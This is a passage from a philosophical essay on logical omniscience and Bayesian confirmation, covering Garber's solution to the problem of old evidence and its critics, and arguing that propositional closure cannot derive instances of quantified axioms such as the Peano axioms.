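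Depth-bounded logics above depth 0 do not escape this argument. D'Agostino says that their consequence relations are not transitive and that depths add up, so if one conclusion takes depth j and the next takes depth k, the two together may take depth j + k. The pigeonhole contradictions show why transitivity fails. Each use of the resolution rule is an inference of depth 1, since the agent only has to consider whether A is true or false. A long enough chain of resolution steps exposes any pigeonhole contradiction. If depth 1 were transitive, an agent at depth 1 would find all of these contradictions, but it misses the large ones.

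Depth 0 is transitive, so that part of the argument doesn't apply to it. It still doesn't produce a Boolean algebra, because "A or B" and "B or A" belong to different classes. The ordinary laws of probability would also undo its restrictions, because they give "A or not A" probability 1 and so require the agent to be certain of a sentence it can't infer. Paolo Baldi and Hykel Hosni have proposed replacing ordinary probabilities here with upper and lower bounds, which get closer together as the permitted depth increases.

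Gaifman keeps ordinary probabilities by limiting which sentences may appear in a proof, not how long the proof may be. Propositional closure also keeps them, by limiting the kinds of inference but not how much computation they take. Tautological consequence is transitive however many steps it takes, and the classes of tautologically equivalent sentences form a Boolean algebra. So a Bayesian who wants to model ignorance of mathematics without rebuilding probability theory has a reason to accept an agent that can fill in impossibly large truth tables.

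## Garber's use of the model: entailment as an unanalysed sentence

In the early 1980s the philosopher Daniel Garber accepted this trade-off to solve a problem about scientific evidence. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, shifts a little on every circuit. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that it shifts faster than Newton's theory can explain. The excess is tiny, about 43 seconds of arc per century. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounts for this excess. According to Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, practically all physicists have since regarded Mercury's motion as powerful support for the theory.

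Bayesians have trouble explaining why. On their usual account, evidence e confirms a hypothesis h for a person when her probability for h given e is higher than her probability for h. But astronomers in 1915 were already certain of the excess, so P(e) = 1. It follows that P(h and e) = P(h), and therefore:

P(h given e) = P(h and e) / P(e) = P(h)

So e does not confirm h. Clark Glymour raised this difficulty, known as the problem of old evidence, in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). His other examples were Copernicus, who argued from observations made over thousands of years, and Newton, who argued from laws of planetary motion that Kepler had already established.

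Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, distinguishes the historical question of how a fact Einstein already knew could have raised his confidence in 1915 from the question of why Mercury's motion still counts as good evidence today, even though hearing about it again changes nobody's mind. Garber suggests that it counts because learning it would raise our confidence if we did not already know it. Eells (1990), in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, prefers to rely on what actually happened, and counts e as evidence for h if learning e once raised the person's confidence in h.

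This makes the order of discovery matter. In Eells's example, h has probability 0.5 at first, 0.7 given e, 0.9 given another fact f, and 0.8 given both. Learning e first raises someone's confidence in h from 0.5 to 0.7, but learning it after f lowers their confidence from 0.9 to 0.8. Eells is not sure this is a defect. For those who think it is, he passes on Brian Skyrms's suggestion to compare the probability of h given all the evidence with its probability given all the evidence except e. Here those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, so e counts against h regardless of which fact was learned first.

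Garber answers the historical question by arguing that the new discovery in 1915 was that general relativity entails the old fact about Mercury. If a scientist designs a hypothesis to fit some evidence, she knows from the start that it fits, and her initial confidence already reflects this. Einstein did not design his theory that way. But a logically omniscient Einstein would have known every consequence of the theory as soon as he thought of it, so he could not have discovered the entailment later. Garber therefore needs an agent that can be unaware of some logical consequences.

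The statistician I. J. Good had already proposed that such an agent raise P(e given h) to 1 when it discovers that h entails e, and adjust its other probabilities to fit. This doesn't help with Mercury, because when e is old evidence, P(e given h) is already 1 and the agent has nothing to change.

### A language for one problem

Garber proposes that when the agent learns that h entails e, it should update as it would on any other evidence, so that its new probability for h is its old probability for h given "h entails e". This has an effect only if "h entails e" starts with a probability between 0 and 1. Coherence, the standard set by the Dutch book argument, seems to forbid that. If h entails e, it does so in every possible state of the world, so anyone who bets against the entailment is sure to lose.

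Garber answers that the possible states depend on what the model is for. "Global" Bayesians imagine a scientific robot with a single language for all of science, and its possible states are the logically possible ones. He doubts that such a language exists, and points out that working statisticians don't use one. "Local" Bayesians want something like a "hand-held calculator", into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to her current problem. The calculator treats these sentences as unanalysed wholes, though the scientist uses their meanings when she sets the initial probabilities or checks an observation.

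Garber builds the calculator's language in two stages. The first language, L, contains infinitely many atomic sentences and all the compounds the connectives form from them. He then extends L to L* by adding a new atomic sentence, "A entails B", for every two sentences A and B of L, and again forming all the compounds. "General relativity entails Mercury's excess motion" is a prime sentence of L*, so the model ignores its internal structure, as propositional closure ignores that of a quantified sentence. The possible states are all the assignments of true and false to the atomic sentences of L*, so coherence requires only Boolean omniscience, which is certainty about all tautologies.

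So far, "A entails B" could mean anything. To make it behave like an entailment, Garber adds a condition he calls K*:

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B")

Under K*, a state in which A is true, A entails B and B is false must have probability 0. This is modus ponens in terms of probability. So an agent certain that A entails B is also certain of "if A then B", and an agent certain that A entails two contradictory sentences is certain that A is false. But K* does not make entailment transitive, so the agent can be certain that A entails B and that B entails C, and still doubt that A entails C. Garber could add a rule against this, but he warns that each extra rule brings the agent closer to logical omniscience.

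K* might already have brought omniscience back, so Garber proves that it doesn't. There is a way of assigning probabilities that satisfies K* and gives every entailment sentence a value strictly between 0 and 1, unless A is a tautology and B a contradiction, in which case the value is 0. The proof starts with probabilities for L that are 0 only for contradictions, and extends them to L* as follows:

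- If A is not a tautology, "A entails B" behaves exactly like some sentence incompatible with A, such as "not A". Both sides of K* are then 0.
- If A is a tautology and B is not, "A entails B" behaves like B.
- If both are tautologies, it behaves like any atomic sentence of L.

This proves that the requirements are consistent, but the agent it describes is very odd. If the agent learned that general relativity entails anything at all, it would conclude that general relativity is false. The agent is also certain of only the tautologies among the sentences of L, so it has no old evidence. Garber therefore needed another theorem to cover the case of Mercury.

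### From 0.4 to 0.75

He illustrates that theorem with an agent that is certain of e and gives probability 0.4 to h and 0.4 to "h entails e". The states where e is false all have probability 0. The others are:

| h | h entails e | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.3 |
| true | false | 0.1 |
| false | true | 0.1 |
| false | false | 0.5 |

K* holds because it forbids only states where e is false, and e is certain throughout. When the agent learns that h entails e, the first and third rows remain, with a total probability of 0.4. The probability of h therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If the agent had learned that h does not entail e, the probability of h would have dropped to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

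The theorem says that this is possible for any starting probabilities of h and "h entails e" strictly between 0 and 1, as long as h and e are not already connected by truth tables in certain ways. But a rise is not required. Call the probability in the first row x. With the same starting values of 0.4, x can be anything from 0 to 0.4, and the new probability of h is x/0.4:

| x | Probability of h after learning that h entails e |
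|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 1 |

So the agent's prior opinions decide whether discovering that h entails e raises the probability of h, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Garber notes that the discovery raises it exactly when the agent thinks h is more likely to entail e if h is true than if h is false. In his example these probabilities are 0.75 and about 0.17. He admits that he could not find an illuminating general description of when the first should be higher.

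Richard Jeffrey offered an argument the same year. He assumed that the agent's confidence in h would not fall if it learned that h entails one of e and its negation, without learning which. Since e is certain, h must be false if it entails the negation, so learning that h entails e must raise the agent's confidence in h. Eells objects that an agent might have no idea which of the two h entails, and give both entailments the same probability. Jeffrey's assumption then implies that learning that h entails e at least doubles the probability of h, which is impossible if h starts at 0.6. Sprenger (2014), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, adds that learning that a theory makes more predictions may be a good reason to investigate it, but is hardly a reason to think it true.

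Eells doubts that any general assumption will work. Jeffrey himself described a theory of acupuncture that implies the correct value for the gravitational red shift, a change in the color of light caused by gravity. This implication would make the theory less credible, because such a theory probably implies everything. Whether a discovered entailment supports a theory depends on what the theory and the evidence are about, so Eells recommends studying particular historical cases. Garber had also left this work for later, guessing that the history would support him.

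### Where the calculator is blind

Garber defends his requirement that the agent know all tautologies of L* by calling it "a far cry from logical omniscience". Scientists who ask whether a theory entails some observation are usually asking about quantified statements in a richer language, and knowing the tautologies of L* doesn't settle such questions.

Treating entailment as an unanalysed sentence has an odd consequence in simple cases. Let A be "p and q" and B be "p". The agent must be certain of "if p and q, then p", yet may give probability 0.4 to "'p and q' entails 'p'". Garber says this is not a formal contradiction, because knowing that a sentence is true is different from knowing that it is valid. Anyone bothered by this can add a rule that gives "A entails B" probability 1 whenever "if A then B" is a tautology of L. Garber sees no particular need for the rule, but it would do little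 harm, since it doesn't affect the quantificational cases.

The rule does not satisfy Eells. Suppose that h and e are complicated propositional compounds when written out in full, and that a truth table would show that h entails e. The model treats them as atomic sentences, so the scientist may doubt the entailment. But L also contains compounds with the same structure as h and e, and she must be certain that the first of these implies the second. Eells asks why she would see the entailment between those compounds but miss it between h and e. Howson calls this "selective blindness" and notes that a model with first-order logic built in would have the same problem.

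A defender of Garber could reply that the scientist chooses what to enter, and that if she can easily see that h entails e, she should give the entailment probability 1 or enter both sentences in full. This is sensible, but it relies on her own judgment of which connections are easy to see, and a model of bounded knowledge was supposed to settle that. Eells thinks the line between easy and hard connections should depend on the complexity of the logical facts, whatever branch of logic they belong to, but he leaves it to others to develop a measure of complexity. D'Agostino's depth is one candidate for propositional logic, although it gives up transitivity.

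In his 2004 paper Gaifman objected that the approach does not model limited resources at all. Suppose a scientist enters fifty hypotheses and fifty pieces of evidence, along with a sentence for each claim that a given hypothesis entails a given piece of evidence. She then has 2,600 atomic sentences and must recognize every tautology that can be built from them. Nothing in the model connects the probability she gives to an entailment with the length of its proof or how hard she has looked for one. Garber could fairly answer that he set out to explain how discovering an entailment affects a scientist's other opinions, not how she discovers it. But this still leaves him with only a very rough account of who is able to make such discoveries.

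### What the new sentence means

Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, questions whether Garber's new sentence is about entailment at all. He imagines a stubborn Bayesian who insists that Einstein must have learned some proposition in 1915, because people rationally change their minds only by learning propositions. The Bayesian has no idea which proposition it was, so he gives it a name, which solves nothing. Garber does better only if his sentence means that h entails e. K* is a poor guarantee of that, because the sentence "h and e" also satisfies it, as Garber points out in a note.

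Van Fraassen thinks the sentence should also obey some form of conditional proof, the rule that if B can be derived from the supposition A, then A entails B. He expresses this with a set of alternative probability functions the agent might have. If B is certain given A in all of them, the agent must be certain that A entails B. The natural alternatives are those the agent could reach from its present opinions by learning. But learning never raises a probability of 0, so an agent that is now certain of e remains certain of it in all of them. The rule then requires the agent to be certain already that h entails e, whatever h is. Van Fraassen proves that under this rule "A entails B" always has the same probability as the ordinary conditional "if A then B", and the problem of old evidence returns.

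The only way he sees to avoid the problem is to include alternatives in which the agent doesn't know e. That means asking what scientists would have believed in 1915 if nobody had noticed Mercury's excess motion. A century of astronomy would have had to go very differently, and he sees no way to say what anyone would then have thought of Einstein's theory.

I think this objection asks too much of conditional proof.

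An ordinary conditional proof uses only the supposition and logic as premises, so a theory of digestion does not entail Mercury's motion just because that motion is already known. Van Fraassen's version also allows known facts as premises. Garber had explicitly rejected a rule with the same effect, that certainty of "if A then B" requires certainty of "A entails B". Garber's optional rule about tautologies is a more modest form of conditional proof and needs no alternative histories. It also rules out reading "h entails e" as "h and e", because "e entails e" would then just mean e, and the agent would have to be certain of every sentence of L. Many other unintended readings remain, so the scientist has to supply the intended one herself, as she already does for h and e.

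### The evidence or the entailment?

Physicists say that Mercury's motion supports general relativity, but on Garber's account the support comes from a fact of logic. Howson regards this as a devastating failure. He adds that Gödel's method of coding formulas as numbers turns "h entails e" into a statement of arithmetic, and he finds it bizarre that arithmetic should confirm a theory of gravity. He agrees that discovering the entailment almost certainly caused the increase in confidence, but says that a drug could also cause such an increase.

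Howson proposes to evaluate the evidence without treating it as already certain. Bayes's theorem can be written in terms of odds:

odds of h after e = odds of h before e × P(e given h) / P(e given not h)

General relativity entails the excess motion, so the top of the fraction is 1. The motion was extremely unlikely on the only rival theory, so the bottom is very small. If the bottom were 0.01, odds of 1 to 10 would become 10 to 1. This explains well why Mercury's motion is evidence for general relativity. But the top of the fraction is 1 only for someone who knows that the theory entails the motion. Howson says he is describing how an ideal robot would reason "when informed" of this, whereas Garber asked how learning it affects a scientist who didn't know it.

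Sprenger combines the two approaches. He keeps Garber's sentence "h entails e" but evaluates it with the probabilities of an imagined scientist who understands the theories and doesn't know the full record of observations, so that e is uncertain. He then makes three assumptions:

1. If h is true and entails e, then e is certain.
2. If h is false, the probability of e is positive and does not depend on whether h entails it.
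3. If h is true but does not entail e, the probability of e is less than a certain ratio: the odds that h entails e if h is true, divided by the odds that h entails e if h is false.

He defends the second with a story about Steven, who has had to cancel a ski trip. If Steven mentions that he would have bought a new jacket for the trip, we learn nothing about whether he will buy one anyway. The third is easy to satisfy if the entailment is about equally likely either way, because the ratio is then close to 1.

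Sprenger proves from these assumptions that h is more probable given both e and the entailment than given e alone. For example, suppose h has probability 0.4 and the entailment has probability 0.1, whether or not h is true. Let e have probability 1 where h is true and entails it, and 0.1 otherwise. Then h has probability 0.56 given e alone, 0.87 given e and the entailment, and still 0.4 given the entailment alone. So the discovery confirms h only in combination with the fact about Mercury, which removes much of the strangeness Howson complained of. But the proof relies on another set of imagined opinions, and van Fraassen's doubts apply to them. Sprenger answers that scientists routinely judge how probable an observation would be if a theory were true or false, for instance when they review one another's papers, without first working out an alternative history of science.

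Howson reports that Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson made a different change in 2015, replacing entailment with two sentences about explanation: that h satisfactorily explains e, and that its nearest competitor does. Given four constraints on these sentences, learning that h explains e raises the probability of h, and e need not have any particular probability. This covers theories that explain their evidence without entailing it. Howson thinks the approach is still selectively blind. If the agent's background knowledge includes the standards for a good explanation, it may already imply that h explains e, and a coherent agent would have to be certain of anything so implied. A local Bayesian would again reply that this implication lies outside the calculator.

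### De Finetti's prices

These solutions allow doubt about logic by leaving the structure of some sentences out of the calculation. De Finetti's own theory of coherence is flexible in a different way, because it lets a person's opinions have gaps. She names a fair price for each uncertain quantity, and an opponent chooses how much to buy or sell at that price. Her prices are coherent if no combination of trades guarantees her a loss. She doesn't have to price every compound of the things she has already priced.

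The gaps don't help her much with mathematics. The sixth decimal digit of π is 2, but suppose she hasn't worked it out and considers all ten digits equally likely. Her fair price for a bet that pays the digit in dollars is then the average, $4.50. An opponent can sell her the bet at that price and pay her $2, gaining $2.50 in every possible state of the world. Her only coherent price is $2. She can decline to name a price, but then she has expressed no opinion about the digit.

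Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, discuss such cases as a challenge from the statistician Leonard Savage, who asked how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing. One existing strategy they identify is to relax the rules about which compound events must have probabilities. Garber's restricted language is a strategy of this kind. Another strategy is Good's "Statistician's Stooge", which they link to a failure to use all of one's evidence. They propose instead to keep the strict standard and measure how far a person falls short of it.

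A rate of incoherence is the loss a person can be forced to take divided by the amount at stake. Carol put up $22 on three bets that were certain to cost her at least $2, so she loses at least 9 cents for every dollar she risks. Someone who prices the digit of π at 4.5 is also incoherent to some degree and can fix this by calculating the digit, whereas on Garber's approach she could have been perfectly coherent before calculating it.

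## Why quantified axioms are opaque

Allowing an agent to be coherent before it calculates also allows it to miss inferences that need no calculation. For example, all men are mortal, and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal. Anyone who accepts the first two sentences sees that the third follows, but an agent with only propositional closure misses it. The essay on Meaningness explains that propositional logic can at best express the argument as "if a and b, then c", with one letter for each sentence. This is not a tautology, so propositional logic can't connect the three sentences, just as it can't connect the sentences about Kelly and the grizzly cub.

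The agent misses other connections for the same reason. It can't make any of these inferences:

- from "b is a cube" to "something is a cube";
- from "for every x, x is a cube" to "for every y, y is a cube", which only changes the letter;
- from "everything is a cube" and "everything is small" to "everything is a cube and small", or back again;
- from "something is not both a cube and large" to "something is either not a cube or not large".

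The last one is especially odd, because the agent makes the same inference when the sentences are about a named object b. It knows how "not", "and" and "or" interact, but can't use this knowledge inside a quantifier.

*The Logic of Quantifiers* (Cohen, 2004), a set of course notes, explains why connectives alone can't determine whether an argument with quantifiers is valid. If we change "everything" to "something" throughout the argument about cubes and small things, it becomes: something is a cube, something is small, so something is a cube and small. This is invalid, since the cube and the small thing may be different objects. But both arguments have the same connectives in the same places, so a method based only on connectives has to accept both or reject both. Propositional logic rejects both, and so never leads from truth to falsehood.

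This caution sometimes protects the agent from an error. One of Cohen's examples is an invalid argument that a hasty reader might mistake for modus ponens: there is something that is small if it is a cube, and something is a cube, so something is small. In a world that contains only a large pyramid and a large cube, the pyramid makes the first premise true because it is not a cube. The cube makes the second premise true, but nothing is small. The agent treats the premises and the conclusion as three unrelated prime sentences, so it does not infer the conclusion.

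### Arithmetic without a single sum

The Peano axioms show how much the agent loses. Write S(x) for the number after x, so that 1 is S(0). A common version of the axioms begins like this:

- for every x, S(x) ≠ 0
- for every x and every y, if S(x) = S(y), then x = y
- for every x, x + 0 = x
- for every x and every y, x + S(y) = S(x + y)
- for every x, x × 0 = 0
- for every x and every y, x × S(y) = (x × y) + x

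There is also an induction axiom for each property F that the language can express:

if F(0), and for every x, if F(x) then F(S(x)), then for every x, F(x)

Some properties involve a second number, as in "x + y = y + x". In those cases "for every y" goes in front of the whole induction axiom. Finally, two general laws govern identity. Everything is identical to itself, and for every x and every y, if x = y, then whatever is true of x is true of y. (The second law is really a list of axioms, one for each property.)

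The only quantifier-free sentences in the propositional closure of all these axioms are tautologies. The proof is short:

1. Take any quantifier-free sentence Q that is not a tautology. Some assignment of true and false to its atomic parts makes Q false.
2. Keep those values, and give the other atomic sentences any values at all. Make every sentence that begins with "for every" true. Nothing prevents this, because these are all prime sentences.
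3. Every axiom that begins with "for every" is now true. The remaining axioms are induction axioms of the form shown above. Each is a conditional whose consequent begins with "for every", and a conditional with a true consequent is true.
4. All the axioms are therefore true while Q is false, so Q is not a tautological consequence of them.

"0 + 0 = 0" is an atomic sentence, so it is not a tautology, and the agent knows neither it nor its negation. The agent also has no opinion on whether 2 + 2 = 4, or whether 0 and 1 are different numbers, even though one of its axioms is that 0 is not the successor of any number.

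Some textbooks count the laws of identity as part of logic, so one might also give the agent those laws for every named number. It would then know that 0 = 0, and that if 0 + 0 = 0 then S(0 + 0) = S(0). These laws still aren't enough for any real arithmetic. If "s = t" is counted as true exactly when s and t are the same string of symbols, every one of the new identity sentences is true, but "0 + 0 = 0" is false because "0 + 0" and "0" are different strings. Defining "for every" in terms of "for some", as Garrabrant and colleagues do, doesn't help either, because the same proof works if every sentence that begins with "for some" is counted as false.

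A world of this kind lets Mersenne accept ordinary arithmetic and still believe that 2^67 − 1 is prime, which was presented earlier as an advantage of the model. But the model allows this only by treating Cole's factorization exactly like 0 + 0 = 0. Both are quantifier-free consequences of the axioms that the agent cannot derive from them. A good model of Mersenne would instead explain why he could add but missed the factors of 2^67 − 1.

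### What induction still does

The agent can still put an induction axiom to some use. Let F(x) be "0 + x = x". The axioms state only that x + 0 = x, with the zero on the other side, so even a mathematician needs induction to prove F for every number. Suppose a teacher tells the agent two things:

- 0 + 0 = 0
- for every x, if 0 + x = x, then 0 + S(x) = S(x)

The agent joins them with "and", which gives it the "if" part of the induction axiom for F. It then concludes by modus ponens that 0 + x = x for every x. This is a theorem, and a textbook proof would end with the same step. If the agent instead learned that 0 + 0 = 0 and that the general conclusion was false, it would infer that the teacher's second statement was false.

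Now the teacher asks whether 0 + 1 = 1. The agent can't answer, even though it has just proved that adding any number to 0 gives that number. It also can't say whether 0 + y = y for every y, which is the same result with the variable renamed. A child who has never heard of induction could answer the teacher's question using only the teacher's two statements. Applied to 0, the second statement implies that if 0 + 0 = 0, then 0 + 1 = 1. Since 0 + 0 = 0, the child can conclude that 0 + 1 = 1, and then that 0 + 2 = 2 in the same way.

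### Ninety percent sure of all, ten percent sure of one

Degrees of belief have the same gap. A generalization can't be true unless all its instances are, so nobody who understands it should be more confident of the generalization than of an instance. But the two are separate prime sentences in this model, so an agent may give "for every x, F(x)" probability 0.9 and F(0) probability 0.1:

| for every x, F(x) | F(0) | Probability |
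|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.1 |
| true | false | 0.8 |
| false | true | 0 |
| false | false | 0.1 |

The second row is impossible in first-order logic, yet it has most of the probability. Other numbers would also fit, but the second row must have at least 0.8 because F(0) is true with probability only 0.1.

A bookmaker who knows first-order logic can exploit this agent. At these odds, the agent will pay $9 for a ticket worth $10 if F holds of every number. It will also sell for $1 a ticket that pays $10 if F(0) is true. If both sentences are true or both are false, the agent loses $8. If only F(0) is true, it loses $18. It would gain $2 only if F held of every number but not of 0, which is impossible. Carol's odds, which also guaranteed a loss, are incoherent under the model because her mistake concerned the word "or". This agent's mistake concerns "every", so its odds are perfectly coherent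 under the model.

The agent also learns badly. If it learns that F(0) is false, only the second and fourth rows remain, and the probability of "for every x, F(x)" falls only from 0.9 to 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, even though the agent has found a counterexample. If it instead becomes certain of the generalization, the probability of F(0) rises only from 0.1 to about 0.11.

A scientist using Garber's calculator would not enter such numbers, but only because she already knows that one sentence implies the other. The model's rules permit them.

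### The objection and its premises

These results support an objection to propositional closure as a model of what people know:

1. A person who knows a generalization has its simple instances within reach.
2. The propositional closure of a set of generalizations includes none of their simple instances, apart from tautologies.
3. The axioms of mathematics and the laws of science are generalizations.

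If all three are true, the model leaves out the most elementary applications of mathematical and scientific knowledge.

The claim about propositional closure follows from the proof for the Peano axioms, since the same argument works for any base whose members all begin with "for every". A defender can reply that nobody's base contains only such sentences. People who accept the axioms also learned at school that 2 + 3 = 5, and the model can include such facts in the base individually. This accounts for memorized sums. But a person asked for 4,817 + 0 has probably never memorized the answer. She gives it at once because she knows that adding 0 changes nothing, and a list of remembered sums doesn't explain how she can do this for any number.

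Another reply is that many problems involve no generalizations. *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?* argued from examples of poker hands and balls in an urn, and Garber's local problems contain only the sentences a scientist chooses to enter. When the objects are few and have names, the scientist can even express a generalization without "every". Cohen notes that in a world of just four objects, a, b, c and d, "everything is a cube" always has the same truth value as "a is a cube and b is a cube and c is a cube and d is a cube". If the scientist enters the longer sentence, the agent can infer each instance from it. For an urn with ten numbered balls, this fully answers the objection.

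This reply does not work for numbers, because no finite sentence can include them all, or for ravens, because nobody has a list of them. Garber himself expected that the implications scientists care about would mostly involve quantifiers. The reply does work for card games and similar problems, but the model was meant to represent people who are ignorant of mathematics, and mathematics cannot avoid generalizations.

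*Questioning Epistemic Requirements* (Drucker 2019) gives a counterexample to a principle stronger than the claim that instances are within reach. Under this principle, which Drucker calls Universal Elimination, anyone who believes that everything is F must soon believe, of any given object, that it is F. In the counterexample, Helena believes that anyone who likes Mizoguchi's films also likes Kurosawa's. While rushing for a train, she overhears a stranger say that they like Mizoguchi. She is thinking about platforms, and it would be absurd to call her irrational for not concluding that the stranger likes Kurosawa. Drucker adds that the principle might require people to form infinitely many beliefs.

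He uses the same story against the corresponding principle for modus ponens, and he repairs both principles the same way. A person has to draw the conclusion only if believing it is one of her options, and it normally becomes an option when it would answer a question she has. If Helena wonders whether the stranger likes Kurosawa, she should conclude that the stranger does. Dogramaci also tied the duty to infer to a person's interests. This conditional duty is enough for the opacity objection, because the objection concerns what people can work out when they ask. A student who accepts that x + 0 = x for every x, and who wonders whether 0 + 0 = 0, can work out that it does.

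Under propositional closure, anyone who accepts A also counts as believing "A or B" for every sentence B in the language. A defender of the model therefore can't easily object that the instances of a quantified axiom would add infinitely many beliefs. If the disjunctions are harmless because the model describes only what the agent is in a position to conclude, the instances would be harmless too.

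Not all instances are within reach, however. If we write 10^100 as 0 with an S in front for each step of counting, the resulting instance of "x + 0 = x" has more symbols than the observable universe has atoms, so nobody could write it down. This is why the objection mentions only simple instances. A precise model would need a definition of "simple", perhaps a limit on length like Gaifman's. But the difficulty of choosing a definition is no reason to leave out "0 + 0 = 0", which has five symbols. Propositional closure has no limit on length either, since if it contains A, it also contains "A and A and A", continued for 10^100 repetitions.

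### Is instantiation less basic than modus ponens?

Universal instantiation is the step from a generalization to one of its instances. The model lets an agent use modus ponens without limit but never universal instantiation, so a defender needs a reason to treat the two rules differently. Many philosophers treat them alike. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, discuss Quine's view that logic is open to revision like any scientific theory. To show how shocking this view is, they give three principles that are hard to imagine being refuted: "if P, then P", modus ponens and universal instantiation.

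*The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* (Fairbank and Hlobil, 2025) retells Saul Kripke's story of a man who lacks only the ability to instantiate, that is, to infer an instance from a universal statement. The man is cooperative and believes that all ravens are black. You show him a closed box, tell him there is a raven inside, and ask whether it is black. He doesn't know. You then teach him that all universal statements imply each of their instances. He believes you, but he still can't say what color the raven is. To use this principle, he would have to apply it to the statement "all ravens are black", and that is itself an instantiation, which he can't perform.

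An agent with propositional closure is in the same position. The sentence "Every universal statement implies each of its instances" also begins with "every". If it is added to the base, the world that makes all such sentences true still makes the whole base true, and "0 + 0 = 0" can still be false in that world. So accepting additional general principles, including principles about generalizations, will never enable the agent to infer instances from the ones it has.

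Modus ponens has the same feature, in that a person who can't make the inference gains nothing by agreeing that it is correct. *Changing Our Logic* (Devitt and Roberts, 2023) traces Kripke's point to Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but refuses the conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The Tortoise adds this to his premises and still refuses the conclusion, and so on without end.

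Finn (2019) argues in *Limiting logical pluralism* that every rule of inference is universal and conditional in form. Modus ponens, for example, is the rule that for all sentences A and B, if you have A and "if A then B", you may infer B. Using it on two particular sentences means applying a general rule to a case, which on her view already presupposes instantiation. Taken literally, this would mean that no agent could have modus ponens without being able to instantiate.

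That goes too far for an agent like this one. Finn's argument is about following a rule because one accepts it, which she distinguishes from merely behaving as the rule requires. A program that fills in truth tables does not need to read a rule and apply it to a case, because its programmer has already made it behave as the rule requires. So the agent is possible, though its skill with "if" looks more like a mechanism than understanding.

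Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) are skeptical about the problem and argue that it affects no significant revision of logic. Even if they are right, the man with the raven is still missing something as elementary as what the Tortoise is missing. This comparison between the two rules doesn't depend on whether anyone ever changes their logic.

Some philosophers would say that he doesn't understand the word "all". According to inferentialism, to understand a logical word is to be able or disposed to make the inferences that go with it. Fairbank and Hlobil report that most defenders of Kripke's argument consider this objection premature, and that one of them thinks it only moves the problem to the level of meaning. But inferentialism is a serious threat to propositional closure. The base is supposed to contain the sentences an agent accepts, and if the agent doesn't understand "for every", it accepts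 "for every x, x + 0 = x" only in the way someone might sign a document in a language she can't read.

The rules do differ in one way. If the man with the raven also accepted "if all ravens are black, then this raven is black", he could reach the answer by modus ponens, without instantiating anything. A large enough stock of such conditionals can replace instantiation, but the Tortoise shows that no stock of premises can replace modus ponens, so in this sense modus ponens is the more basic rule. But people don't learn the axioms of arithmetic along with a separate conditional for every number. They use instantiation to produce each conditional when they need it.

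The difficulty of instantiation doesn't justify treating it differently either. To instantiate a generalization, the agent only has to copy it without its quantifier and replace the variable with a name. In the model, the agent can't take this step, even though it can fill in a truth table with 2^300 rows. So any good reason for leaving instantiation out must concern what the agent could prove by repeating it without limit.

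## Adding instances turns propositional closure into first-order logic

An agent with propositional closure can't infer 0 + 0 = 0 from "for every x, x + 0 = x". It can do so once its base also includes this sentence:

if for every x, x + 0 = x, then 0 + 0 = 0

The agent can then derive the instance from the axiom by modus ponens. The new sentence is false in every world where the axiom is true and the instance is false, so the agent can rule those worlds out. The same repair works for degrees of belief. If the agent is certain that "for every x, F(x)" implies F(0), it can no longer be more confident of the generalization than of the instance.

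With enough added sentences of this kind and a few others, the agent gets the whole of first-order logic. Enderton, in the textbook *A Mathematical Introduction to Logic*, proves that a sentence is provable from a base exactly when it is a tautological consequence of the base plus a fixed set of logical axioms. The axioms come in six groups:

- every tautology;
- "if everything is F, then t is F", for every name t;
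- "if every F is G, then if everything is F, everything is G";
- "if A, then for every x, A", where A does not mention x;
- "x = x";
- "if x = y, then if x is F, y is F", where "x is F" is atomic.

Putting "for every x" in front of an axiom gives another axiom. Enderton defines "for some" as "not for every … not", so it needs no axioms of its own.

In the instantiation axioms, those in the second group, Enderton doesn't allow a replacement containing a variable that a quantifier inside the sentence would capture. Without this restriction, replacing x with y would take us from "for every x, there is some y different from x", which is true whenever there are at least two things, to "there is some y different from y", which is never true.

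An algorithm can identify these axioms by their form, using a truth table for the tautologies. Enderton wants a list of axioms that an algorithm can check. The set of all valid sentences would not qualify, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary sentence is valid.

### Modus ponens as the only rule

In Enderton's system, every line of a proof is in the base, is a logical axiom, or follows from two earlier lines by modus ponens. One half of the theorem follows easily from this. Modus ponens preserves truth, so any assignment that makes the base and the axioms true also makes every line of the proof true, including the last.

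For the other half, suppose that S is a tautological consequence of the base and the axioms. There are infinitely many premises, but by the compactness theorem, finitely many of them, P₁ to Pₙ, are enough to imply S. Then "if P₁, then if P₂, … then if Pₙ, then S" is a tautology, so it is one of the axioms. Applying modus ponens n times gives S.

It may seem odd that such a system can prove new generalizations, since modus ponens never adds a quantifier. Mathematicians usually prove F(x) without assuming anything about x and then conclude that F holds of everything. Enderton shows how to imitate this by putting "for every x" in front of each line of the proof:

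- If the line was a logical axiom, the new line is one too.
- If it came from the base, "if A, then for every x, A" gives the new line.
- If it came from "G" and "if G then H" by modus ponens, the axiom about every F being G gives "for every x, H" from the new versions of those two lines.

Because first-order logic is complete, the propositional closure of a base plus these axioms is the first-order closure of the base. An agent that is certain of all the axioms is therefore certain of every first-order logical truth, which is the omniscience the model was meant to avoid.

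### Two plus two

A small sum needs very few of these additions. Write 1 for S(0), 2 for S(1), 3 for S(2) and 4 for S(3). The base contains the two axioms for addition, and the agent also accepts eight conditionals:

| If … | then … |
|---|---|
| for every x and every y, x + S(y) = S(x + y) | for every y, 2 + S(y) = S(2 + y) |
| for every y, 2 + S(y) = S(2 + y) | 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) |
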